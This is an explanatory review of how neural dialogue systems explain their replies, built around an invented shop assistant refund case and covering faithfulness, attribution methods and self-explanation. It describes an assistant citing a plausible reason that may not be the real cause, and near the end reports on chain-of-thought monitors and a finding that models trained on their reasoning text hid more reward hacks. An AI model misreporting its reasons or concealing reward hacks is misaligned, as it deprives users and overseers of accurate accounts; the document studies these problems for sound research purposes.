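# Natural-language and example-based explanations of neural dialogue systems: what they show and where they fail

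## Dialogue systems and the two kinds of explanation

A dialogue system is a program that produces the next reply in a conversation. Most current ones run on a neural network, a mathematical function with anywhere from under a billion to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values come from training on text. Nobody writes the rules that determine the network's replies, so anyone who depends on a reply, or has to answer for it, must get the reasons for it some other way. A natural-language explanation gives those reasons in a few sentences. An example-based explanation presents earlier conversations that resemble the current one, or training documents that helped shape the reply.

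The demand for explanations is partly commercial. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of seven fields of application, argues that customer-service chatbots must justify their responses to earn users' trust. It adds two constraints specific to conversation: explanations must arrive in real time and must not disrupt the exchange.

### Three ways to build a dialogue system

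How hard it is to explain a reply depends on how the system works. A retrieval chatbot stores past exchanges or prepared answers, finds the stored message closest to the new one, and returns the answer attached to it. Explaining the reply by example takes almost no extra work, because the reply came directly from the matched exchange. But it is still unclear why the matching function scored that exchange highest.

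A task-oriented system works towards a fixed goal such as booking a flight. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the usual design in their university textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. The system keeps a set of slots for the information it needs, such as destination and date. After each user turn, a dialogue-state tracker updates the slots and classifies the user's latest move, such as a request or a denial. A dialogue policy then picks the system's next move, and another component puts it into words. The policy can be a simple set of confidence thresholds. At low confidence the system rejects what it heard, and as confidence rises it first asks "Is that correct?", then confirms in passing, and finally does not confirm at all. With a policy like this, an engineer can explain a move such as "Is that correct?" from the state and the threshold, although a neural network may still fill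 the slots, so a wrong date may have no readable cause. The design goes back to GUS, a travel-planning system from 1977, and in January 2025 Jurafsky and Martin still described Siri and Alexa as generally of this type.

A language-model assistant has no built-in slots and no separate policy. A single network maps the text so far to the next piece of text, and its habits come from training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into four stages:

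- Pretraining adjusts the network to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in billions of tokens of text drawn from the web.
- Instruction tuning continues on a smaller collection of instructions paired with suitable responses.
- Preference alignment uses pairs of candidate replies, one chosen and one rejected by people or by another model, and shifts the network towards the chosen one.
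- Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

Any of these stages can affect a later reply, and the training data varies in quality. In one preference pair in the textbook, the chosen answer falsely claims that Americans call all processed bottled foods "smoothies". Such pairs still seem to help, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one.

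### The refund case

In an invented example, an online shop runs a language-model assistant. The assistant's context, meaning everything it receives before it replies, contains the shop's instructions, a returns policy retrieved from the shop's files, and a customer's message. The policy allows returns within 30 days, with an exception for faulty goods. The customer writes that a kettle bought 40 days ago has stopped heating, and that a member of the support team already promised a refund. The assistant grants the refund and gives the fault as the reason, without mentioning the promise.

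The transcript would be the same whether the assistant granted the refund because of the fault or because of the promise. If the promise decided it, the assistant would have granted the refund for a working kettle too.

### From context to reply

Jurafsky and Martin describe step by step how a dialogue system produces a reply. Software first joins the instructions, any earlier turns and the new message into one string, with markers that show who is speaking. A tokenizer then splits the string into tokens and replaces each with an index number. In the textbook's example, a one-line question about *The Origin of Species* plus two sentences of instructions becomes 29 index numbers. The network then replaces each index with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token.

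These lists pass through the network's layers. The list at one layer and one position in the text is called an activation. In a transformer, the standard architecture, the process can be pictured as a running list at each position to which every layer adds something (Rose-Hulman course slides, 2025). Feedforward layers work on each token alone, but attention heads can carry information from one token's list into another's. This is how information about "faulty" or "promised" can reach the position where the assistant's reply begins.

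At that position the network outputs a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(u_w / τ) / Σ_v exp(u_v / τ)

Here u_w is the logit of token w, the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary and logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At τ = 1 the probabilities are 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises the top word's probability to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At τ = 10 the four probabilities are nearly equal.

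The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. If it always took the most probable token, the same model would give the same reply to the same context. Text produced that way tends to be generic and repetitive, so in practice systems sample.

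Each token the system produces becomes part of the context for the next, so an explanation that follows an answer depends partly on that answer. If the reply in the refund case opens with "Yes", the system may add "because the kettle is faulty" because the phrase fits well after "Yes", whatever produced the "Yes".

### Four things an explanation may be about

Someone who asks why the assistant granted the refund may want to know which parts of the context made the difference. The natural way to check is with a counterfactual, a changed version of the context. For example, one can delete the sentence about the promise, run the assistant again and see whether it still grants the refund.

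The question can also be about the internal computation that turns the context into probabilities. If the promise did matter, it may have worked through something like "staff commitments bind the shop" or "this customer expects agreement". Both routes lead to the same refund in this conversation but could lead to different replies in others. Telling them apart may take evidence from the activations.

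Someone who asks why a network responds to promises this way at all is asking about its training data. The instruction-tuning collection might contain support agents who honour what a colleague has agreed, or the people who ranked reply pairs might have preferred accommodating answers. Influence functions are one way to investigate such causes. They estimate, without retraining, how the model would change if one training example counted for more or less. Training data and context are easy to separate in principle, since an ordinary conversation does not alter the weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever a model learns from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

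The remaining factor is chance. Suppose the network starts its reply with "Yes" with probability 0.7 and "Unfortunately" with probability 0.3, other openings are negligible, and the opening determines whether the customer gets a refusal. Then about three in ten customers who send this exact message are refused. At a temperature of 0.5 the share falls to about 16 percent, and if the network always picks the most probable token it falls to zero. The context, the computation and the training data can together explain the 0.7, but not why this particular customer got a "Yes". Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper on language models' explanations of their own outputs, note that the same model with the same input can produce different outputs and different explanations of them, so a single run is not definitive evidence about either.

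### The same reply explained in words and by examples

If the customer asks why, the assistant may answer that it approved the refund because the policy exempts faulty goods from the 30-day limit. This is a self-explanation, text in which a system gives reasons for its own reply. Many assistants also write reasoning text before they answer, which might mention the policy, the fault and the promise. Sun (2026) notes in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers introduced reasoning text mainly to improve performance on hard tasks, and that its use as an explanation is secondary. A researcher or another model can also describe the activations in words, for example "information about an earlier commitment is present where the reply begins". All three are in English, but the last is a claim about the network's interior, while the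 self-explanation cites only the policy and the fault.

A model generates a self-explanation token by token, just as it generates the reply. Herrewijnen and colleagues infer that genuine introspection is unlikely, because the model has no access to the process that generated its output. This seems too strong as stated. Attention heads can draw on activations at earlier positions, including those that produced the reply, so some trace of the earlier computation is available. Whether the wording of the explanation depends on that trace needs to be tested empirically.

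An explanation by examples would look different. It might show a past conversation in which a support agent refunded a toaster after 50 days because its heating element had failed, or a training document, such as a staff manual that tells agents to honour a colleague's promise. The toaster conversation would be chosen because it resembles the refund case, and it may never have been in the training data. The manual would be included only if it helped to form the weights, and it need not look much like a chat about a kettle. In a retrieval chatbot, the closest match is also the source of the reply, but in a language-model assistant the two can be different texts.

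Examples also leave more for the reader to interpret. The toaster and kettle cases both involve a fault, a late return and an agreeable agent, and the reader can't tell from the pairing which of these mattered.

### Faithful and plausible

The most important distinction for judging these explanations comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing models in general rather than dialogue systems. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For example, a program trained to imitate human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, with no guarantee that they are faithful.

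Suppose someone runs the counterfactuals on the refund case many times, and the assistant nearly always refuses when the promise is removed but nearly always pays when only the fault is removed. The stated reason, the fault, is then plausible but unfaithful. It cites a real policy clause, and the customer has no reason to doubt it. "I approved this because you mentioned an earlier promise" would be far closer to the truth, but a supervisor who knows the policy might well not believe it. The refund was correct whatever led the assistant to approve it, because the kettle was faulty and the policy entitled the customer to the money.

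A manager who trusts the self-explanation when deciding what the shop should do next will wrongly conclude that the assistant applies the policy, when it actually pays anyone who claims that a promise was made. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a case with higher stakes, in which a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

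Reading an explanation carefully does not reveal whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Better user performance does not show faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct outputs, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Nor does trust show that an explanation is faithful. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a review of 40 studies on trust in chatbots, in which the quality of a system's explanations predicted trust and acceptance. That is good evidence that plausible explanations win people's trust. But Herrewijnen and colleagues cite findings that self-explanations often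 persuade people even when the answer is wrong. They also point out that plausibility varies with the reader's expertise. For example, a customer may accept an account of the returns policy that the person who drafted it would reject.

Faithfulness has a difficulty of its own, which is that nobody has a standard definition of a model's "reasoning process". Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three working assumptions, which they set out without endorsing them all:

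- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

The refund case could easily break the last of these, if the promise changes the decision only when there is also a fault to point to. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three fail for large language models. Identical runs can produce different answers, removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may keep giving the same answer from what it learned in training after the relevant words are removed from the input. This is a reason not to read too much into any one test, but faithfulness is still meaningful, because we can measure whether the promise changes the rate of refunds.

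Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation method to fail on some inputs, because an explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find a counterexample. They therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. The assistant's appeal to the fault, for example, might be worthless when someone mentions a promise but quite reliable otherwise. A shop that knew this could send conversations that mention a promise to a person and rely on the self-explanations in the rest.

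## Choosing what in the reply to explain

When a program labels a film review "negative", an explanation has to account for that label rather than the few other possible labels. A reply in a conversation isn't chosen from a short, fixed list. In the refund case, the assistant could have opened with "Yes", "Of course" or "Sorry to hear that" and still given the refund, or it could have offered a new kettle. Anyone who wants an explanation therefore has to choose which part of the reply to explain, what to compare it with, and which earlier turns may count as causes. These choices can change the explanation even when the conversation and the assistant stay the same.

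### The part of the reply

The easiest unit to specify is the exact wording of the whole reply. But a reply may contain an apology, a decision and a reason, each with its own causes, and a single score mixes them together. A manager usually cares more about the dialogue act, which is what the reply does, such as granting a request, refusing it or asking for a receipt. Many wordings perform the same act, so somebody must decide which act a reply like "I've passed your request to a colleague" counts as.

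Explaining a single phrase is more precise, but it can miss the influence of context on earlier parts of the reply. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) traces a phrase to parts of the context by measuring its probability given the context and everything earlier in the reply. The promise may have no measured effect on "because the kettle is faulty", even if it is why the reply grants the refund, because that phrase follows easily from an opening "Yes".

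### The alternative

"Why did you give a refund?" can mean "Why didn't you refuse?" or "Why didn't you offer a replacement?" The fault or the promise might explain why the assistant didn't refuse, but neither explains why it didn't offer a new kettle.

The literature on explanation calls the unstated alternative a foil. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) illustrates it with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything.

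To find out how people infer the foil, Besch and Gerstenberg gave 200 participants 15 short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group picked the alternative they thought the questioner had in mind. Other groups judged what might happen next, what was most similar to the event, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead correlated most strongly with the chosen foils (0.82), compared with 0.62 for similarity and 0.58 for prior expectation.

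Language models did the same task less consistently. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice matched people's in 12 of 15 scenes and GPT-5.2's in 10, but those of two smaller models matched in only 6 and 5. Guessing among the three options would match in about 5. The questions were about stories and were not part of a conversation. Still, Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil, which takes only a few words.

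### The turns that may count as causes

In a long conversation, the obvious cause of a reply may have earlier causes. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance will provide a full refund. A standard method, which scores all earlier turns in one pass, ranked turn 27 highest, although that turn only confirms the cancellation. The claim comes from the health reason the customer gave in turn 23 and from an insurance record that the agent had looked up with the user ID from turn 3.

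Tokengeist repeats the scoring on each assistant turn it reaches, until it finds text that a user or the operator wrote. On airline and retail conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18 to 87 percent, averaged over four models and two attention-based scoring methods. However, language models produced the reference answers, and Tang and colleagues say their scores measure agreement with those annotations, not with the model's internal causes. The method is good at finding where information came from, but that information may not have determined the reply.

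The assistant's own earlier replies are also possible causes of a reply. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examined a real chat in which a user had received code for one data-visualisation method and asked for another. With the old code in the context, the model carried over a setting that did not belong and introduced a bug. Without the old code, it wrote the new code correctly. However, 36.4 percent of later user turns in the paper's data could be answered from the current message alone, so the list of plausible causes is often short.

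This matters for counterfactuals because if the assistant had already written "I see that a colleague promised you a refund", deleting the customer's sentence would leave the promise in the context. A fair test would have to remove both sentences.

### Three measurable targets

Let x be the context, x′ a changed version of it, and y a reply with tokens y₁ to yₙ. The most common target is the log-probability of one fixed reply:

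L(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here y_<t denotes the reply tokens before position t. The effect of the change is L(y | x) − L(y | x′). *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) divides L by the number of tokens so that the scale does not grow with reply length.

Another target is the share of sampled replies that fall into a category c, such as "grants the refund":

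S_c(x) = (number of replies in c) / N, from N replies sampled with context x

The effect is S_c(x) − S_c(x′). The remaining target compares the reply with a chosen alternative y*:

D(x) = L(y | x) − L(y* | x)

Its effect is D(x) − D(x′).

The three can disagree. Suppose again that the assistant opens with "Yes" with probability 0.7 and "Unfortunately" with probability 0.3, and treat each opening as a whole reply. Deleting the promise lowers "Yes" to 0.07 and raises "Unfortunately" to 0.93. Deleting a friendly greeting from the customer's message also lowers "Yes" to 0.07, but the other 0.63 moves to the more formal "Certainly", and "Unfortunately" stays at 0.3.

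| Deleted from the message | Drop in log-probability of "Yes" | Drop in share of refunds | Drop in "Yes" relative to "Unfortunately" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise | 2.3 | 63 points | 3.4 |
| The greeting | 2.3 | 0 points | 2.3 |

The fixed-reply target gives the greeting and the promise equal weight because it does not distinguish a change of wording from a change of decision. The comparison with "Unfortunately" is only slightly better. It covers only the two named replies, so it leaves out the probability that moved to "Certainly".

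The share of refunds gives the right answer in this case, but it misses differences within a category, such as the reason the assistant gives, and it depends on who or what sorts the replies. It is also noisy, and *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) warns against comparing single outputs. If the true rates are 70 and 30 percent, the true difference is 40 points, and an estimate from ten samples of each version has a standard error of about 20 points. A hundred samples of each reduce the error to about 6.5. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) compares the whole distributions of replies instead of sorting them into categories, and reports how far they differ and whether chance could explain the difference.

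The choice often depends on whether the network's probabilities are available. The two log-probability targets need them, but many commercial services don't provide them. Sampling needs only text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried scoring each new reply by its similarity to the original. On summarisation and question answering, some of these text-only scores produced explanations close to those from log-probabilities.

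When a question is about a decision, as in the refund case, the share of sampled replies that make that decision seems the best default to explain. It is also a natural measure for tests that check a self-explanation by changing the context.

### LERG: which words of the message raise which words of the reply

The fixed-reply target has a longer history in dialogue. Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, presented what they believed was the first work on explaining generated dialogue replies. Their method, LERG, works as follows:

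1. Take a message from a dataset and the reply that a person wrote to it, and split both into tokens.
2. Pick one message token and draw many random partial versions of the message that lack it.
3. For each partial version, compute the model's log-probability of every reply token, once with the picked token put back and once without it.
4. Average the differences, then repeat for the other message tokens.

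For message token i and reply token j, the score over m partial messages x̃ is

Φ_ij = (1/m) Σ_x̃ [log p(y_j | x̃ + x_i, y_<j) − log p(y_j | x̃, y_<j)]

The method produces a grid of scores that add up to roughly log p(y | x) − log p(y), which is how much the whole message raises the log-probability of the reply. In one example, it linked "thanks" in the reply to "would like" in the message, both of which are polite forms.

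This version, LERG_S, adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The main change is the use of logarithms, which makes a rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.02 count as much as one from 0.4 to 0.8, so reply words that were likely anyway don't dominate. A second version, LERG_L, fits a linear model to the effects of the deletions, as the older method LIME does for classifiers.

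Tuan and colleagues tested LERG on two small GPT-type models further trained on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations. They compared it with attention weights, gradients, LIME, Shapley values and random choice. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, which is higher when the model gives a reply a lower probability. Removing the words that LERG_S ranked highest worsened the model's prediction of the human reply 12.8 percent more than removing those its Shapley counterpart ranked highest. When only the top-ranked words remained, LERG_S did 5.1 percent better. LERG_S showed the same pattern on PersonaChat, a set of chats between assigned characters, and on XSum, a set of news summaries.

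In a user study, crowdworkers saw only the fifth of a message's words that an explanation method ranked highest, and picked the human reply from four candidates. They were right 56.03 percent of the time with LERG_S, 53.65 percent with the Shapley counterpart and 46.37 percent with LIME. Random words gave 36.15 percent, which is a better baseline than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Attention weights did slightly worse than random words, at 34.75 percent.

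The user study shows that the selected words are informative to people. The deletion tests are better evidence about the model, but they concern a reply that a person wrote. Tuan and colleagues used a human-written reply because a generated one is only one random draw and may contain accumulated errors. This choice has a drawback in the refund case. If a human agent had refused the customer, LERG would explain the probability that the assistant assigns to that refusal, even though the assistant itself gave the refund. The choice of tokens as the unit of explanation also has little theoretical basis. Phrases gave similar trends, and Tuan and colleagues kept tokens because "the basic unit of dialogues is hard to define".

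ContextCite applies a similar idea to the model's own output. It deletes random sets of sentences from the context and fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities, assuming that only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on question answering and summarisation, not conversation. They also distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. In the refund case, the policy's exception supports the refund, but the promise may have caused it.

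### Why this word rather than that one

A contrastive explanation builds the foil into the calculation. For a single next token the mathematics is simple. The sum in the softmax formula is the same for both words, so it cancels:

log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = (u_a − u_b) / τ

A contrastive explanation of why a model chose one word rather than another depends only on the logits of those two words. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) use the text "Can you stop the dog from", which the 2019 language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary methods tend to highlight the last word, "from", because it rules out ungrammatical continuations. The contrastive method highlights "dog" when explaining why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

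The most direct version erases one input token at a time. With q for the model's output score and x_¬i for the input without token i, the score is

[q(a | x) − q(a | x_¬i)] − [q(b | x) − q(b | x_¬i)]

Gradient methods estimate this with less computation by using the slope of the output. *Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that this estimate still has errors because it treats the model as linear.

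Yin and Neubig tested whether the contrast helps people by asking ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten word pairs, for 4,000 judgments in all. The model was right in half the sentences, so knowing the correct word did not, on average, help students predict the model's choice.

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
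|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38% | 48.25% | n/a |
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 49.75% | 62.12% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.62% | 52.25% | 63.88% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 47.25% | 46.50% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.62% | 52.25% | 64.88% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions were significantly better than the ordinary ones, but the gain was only about 1.5 percentage points. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when an explanation would be most valuable, the students' predictions were close to chance. For erasure, the share of explanations rated useful rose by 18 points while accuracy barely changed. The students also saw an explanation of the same output they were predicting, so the study is a weak test of simulatability, the ability to predict what a system does on other inputs. The study also tested single words in isolated sentences, not conversation.

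*CELL your Model* (2024) extends the contrast to whole replies by searching for a small edit to the prompt that yields a contradictory answer. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the opposite answer when the prompt mentioned "conservatism" instead of "right-wing conservatism". In the refund case, such a search might find that deleting the promise reverses the answer, even if no one had suspected that the promise mattered.

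### Does a good reason make the reply more likely?

People often leave the reason for a reply unsaid because it is common sense. *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation* (Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether dialogue models are sensitive to such reasons. In the paper's example, someone says "I'm so happy" on hearing that an estate agent has found a buyer. A valid explanation is "I found a buyer for the house causes I am so happy".

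They took 1,200 conversations from four datasets and generated about 6,000 explanations with a model trained on explanations of short stories. An explanation counted as valid only if three annotators all agreed that it was relevant, was plausible and did more than repeat an earlier turn. Only 1,560 explanations (26 percent) passed.

Zhou and colleagues then damaged each valid explanation. Some changes broke only the logic, by swapping cause and effect, negating the link ("does not cause") or substituting an explanation that annotators had rejected. Others also broke the English, by shuffling the words, reversing them or dropping 30 percent of them. One test measured whether the model gave the human reply a higher probability after the valid explanation than after the damaged one. The other added "why" after the reply and compared the probabilities the model gave the two explanations.

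When only the logic was broken, the models did little better than guessing. Across DialoGPT, BlenderBot, two sizes of BART and a GPT-2 model trained to use supplied facts, the valid explanation made the reply more probable than the broken one did in 46 to 64 percent of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. The range in the "why" test was 39 to 60 percent. People scored 90 to 100 percent on a sample. When the English was scrambled, most models easily picked out the valid explanation in the "why" test, but for BlenderBot and the smaller BART, the human reply was usually at least as probable after gibberish as after the valid explanation. After training on half of the verified explanations, the smaller BART still scored only around 60 percent when only the logic was broken. The larger BART was no better overall.

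Zhou and colleagues' test shows that these models, which date from 2019 to 2021, could assign a sensible reply a high probability without being sensitive to whether the stated reason for it made sense. Their conclusion that the models fail to understand the common sense behind the replies is broader than the evidence supports. A model could use the right fact and still fail the test because it is insensitive to the direction of cause. "I am so happy causes I found a buyer for the house" is bad logic, but it still mentions the buyer, and that may be enough to make "I'm so happy" more likely. The test also uses human replies, so it cannot show why a model produced a reply of its own.

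## Getting the system to explain itself in words

An engineer can train the assistant in the refund case to explain itself, using explanations that people wrote. The customer can also ask for a reason after the reply, or the assistant can write out its reasoning before it decides. Each method produces a few sentences of English, but what could have influenced them depends on what the assistant had already read and written when it began to produce them.

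### Training on human explanations

Before language models could follow instructions, a network generated explanations in words only if someone had trained it to. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes e-SNLI, a 2018 dataset for this kind of training. It adds about 570,000 human-written explanations to an older collection of sentence pairs, in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A woman is walking her dog in the park" implies "A person is in the park", and the explanation is that a woman is a person and that walking in the park implies being there.

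Camburu hoped that such explanations would also steer networks away from shallow cues. One classifier cited in the thesis distinguished documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94 percent accuracy by using words in the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". But the people who wrote the explanations were justifying the correct label and knew nothing about the network, so a network that imitates their explanations produces plausible ones that are not necessarily faithful to how it made its prediction.

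Camburu built two kinds of network, which differ in whether the label or the explanation comes first. One picks the label and then generates an explanation that can depend on both the sentences and the label, so the label can't depend on the explanation. The other generates the explanation first, and a separate network assigns the label from the explanation alone, so the sentences can affect the label only through the explanation. Even then, the stated reason may not be what determined the label, because the labelling network could rely on a stock phrase like "cannot be" and ignore the rest.

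Camburu also tested whether a network trained on e-SNLI would contradict itself. The search starts from an explanation that the network has given, such as "There is a dog in the image", and goes on as follows:

1. Write a sentence that contradicts the explanation, for example by adding or removing a negation.
2. Ask a second network, trained to work backwards from explanations to inputs, for a new sentence about the same scene that might draw out the contradicting explanation.
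3. Give the new sentence to the original network and see whether it generates exactly that explanation.

The search found a significant number of contradictions in a model that was then state of the art. In Camburu's illustration, the network generates one explanation stating that there is a dog in an image and another, for a different sentence about the same image, stating that there is none. Either the explanations misdescribe how the network decides, or the network really does decide in a contradictory way, and the test can't show which. Passing the test would also prove little, because the assistant could cite the fault in every conversation about a broken kettle, never contradict itself, and still be paying because of the promise.

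### Asking after the reply

Today's assistants will answer "why did you say that?" without any special training. They generate the explanation after the context, the reply and the question, so it can depend on all three, including how the question is worded. For example, "Which rule allows this?" encourages the assistant to cite a rule, whether or not a rule affected the refund.

When the question arrives, the software adds it to the transcript, and the network works on the longer text. It also needs the activations for the earlier text. Software often keeps what it needs of these in a cache, and otherwise the network recomputes them. The numbers come out the same either way, apart from rounding, because of how a transformer computes them:

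h_t^ℓ = F_ℓ(h_1^(ℓ−1), …, h_t^(ℓ−1))

Here h_t^ℓ is the activation at position t after layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is layer ℓ's computation. An activation depends only on text up to its own position, so a later question can't change it. When the assistant starts to explain the refund, its attention heads can therefore access much of what the network computed while choosing "Yes".

The formula also shows limits on what the model can use to explain its answer. Each layer takes input only from the layer below. If a 100-layer network computed something at layer 90 while choosing "Yes", a later position could use it only from layer 91 onwards, which leaves ten layers to turn it into words. No later position receives the output of the last layer, so the model cannot retrieve the 0.3 that it gave to "Unfortunately". The activations also don't show whether the fault or the promise decided the refund, since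 both would probably leave traces either way.

If the assistant wrote reasoning text before the refund and the software has since removed it, the network recomputes the reply's activations from a transcript without that reasoning. The recomputed activations therefore differ from those that produced the reply.

So a correct report is possible. The model may use the traces, or it may infer the cause from the transcript, as an outside reader would. It may also write that the policy allows it, as support agents usually do.

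OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives some evidence that a model's explanation of its own behavior leaves things out. OpenAI asked four of its reasoning models follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?", keeping the original prompt, reasoning and answer in the context. A second model, the monitor, then tried to work out what the first had done. The follow-ups generally helped the monitor when it could read the new reasoning the models wrote before answering, but helped less when it saw only the answers. A customer who asks "why?" usually sees only the answer. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary, and they come from test tasks, not ordinary conversations.

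### The argument from shared process

According to one theoretical argument, self-explanations cannot be faithful. A model generates them by the same next-token process as any other text, and that process has no information about how the model arrived at its earlier words. Without that information, a self-explanation can be right only by luck. Herrewijnen and colleagues base their doubts about introspection on a milder version of this argument from a 2024 paper by Sarkar.

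The system does produce its explanations by the same process as its other output, but very little follows from this. That process also produces correct sums and accurate quotations from the returns policy. Whether its output is correct depends on what information the model has and how it has been trained to use it.

The premise about missing information is only partly right, because the earlier activations are a partial record. A report can also be correct without introspection. Suppose training taught the assistant to honour colleagues' promises, and also taught it that assistants like itself do so. The explanation "I approved this because you mentioned a promise" could then be correct but based on general knowledge. Someone who had read a few thousand of the assistant's conversations could give the same explanation.

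The remaining part of the argument is that nothing in the mechanism forces the explanation to use the available information. Experiments are needed to find out whether models have access to any information about themselves that an outsider couldn't learn from their behaviour.

### How a request to explain can change the reply

A shop might instead put "give your decision and explain it" into the assistant's instructions. The explanation may still come after the decision, but the request now comes before the decision and can influence it. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which asking a model for explanations changed its accuracy, sometimes for the worse. They also cite a finding that the words "Please answer this question" can lower accuracy, so some of the effect may be unrelated to explaining.

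This is easy to check in the refund case by sampling replies with the request to explain, without it, and with an irrelevant instruction of about the same length, then comparing the share of refunds. If only the request to explain changes the share, the explanations describe an assistant that behaves differently from the one customers normally get. The shop could avoid the problem by using the same instruction for every customer.

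### Reasoning before the reply

If the assistant writes its reasons first, they can affect the decision. The reasoning text depends on the context, on chance, and possibly on a leaning towards "Yes" that the network formed before writing. The reply depends on the reasoning text, but unlike in Camburu's explain-first design, it can also depend directly on the context, because attention heads still have access to the customer's message. The reasoning may therefore mention only the fault while the promise influences the reply directly.

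Training affects what a model mentions in its reasoning text. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experimental run that trained on the reasoning text. During that run, the share of reward hacks (exploits of flaws in the scoring) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, propose an arrangement in which neither the answer nor the explanation can influence the other. The model first writes a record of its reasoning, R, from the conversation so far, H. It then produces the answer A and the explanation E in separate runs:

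R = M(H)

A = M(H, R, "ANSWER")

E = M(H, R, "EXPLAIN")

M is the language model, and the words in capitals are commands specifying which of the two to write. The model generates the explanation without access to the answer, so the explanation can't be a rationalization of it.

Cahlik and colleagues trained five small models to imitate simple classifiers. In one task, the model had to multiply each of eight numbers by a fixed weight, add the products and report whether the total was above zero. The explanation showed every step. The table gives results for four of the models, with answers and explanations always generated separately.

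| Model | Answer correct, no record | Explanation correct, no record | The two agree, no record | Answer correct, with record | The two agree, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.0% | 99.0% | 63.0% | 89.0% | 96.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.5% | 100% | 55.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Zephyr SFT | 47.0% | 99.5% | 47.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 47.0% | 100% | 47.0% | 94.5% | 99.5% |

Without a record, the answers were mostly close to chance, while nearly every explanation reached the right result. The arithmetic in the explanations was sound, but it can't have been how the model reached its answers, since the explanations and answers agreed only about half the time. In the usual order, where the answer comes before the explanation, the model might have changed the arithmetic to match the answer.

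When the models used a record, their answers and explanations nearly always agreed, and Cahlik and colleagues observed that the models often copied partial results from it. This is good evidence that the answers and explanations had a common source, but the models were trained specifically to work this way, and the task was classification rather than conversation. An explanation can also be incomplete even if it shares a source with the answer. If the record in the refund case listed the fault, the 40 days and the promise, the model could base its answer on the promise but cite the fault in its explanation.

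### When the reasoning text has to carry the computation

Reasoning text is most trustworthy when the model could not have reached its answer without it. For each token, a network performs a fixed number of sequential steps, one per layer. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, put the largest current models at around 100 layers, about the same as six years ago. When a model writes an intermediate result and reads it back in, it gets another pass through all the layers. If a task needs more sequential steps than one pass provides, the model therefore has to write out intermediate results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several laboratories, partly bases its case for reading models' reasoning on this point, and warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile.

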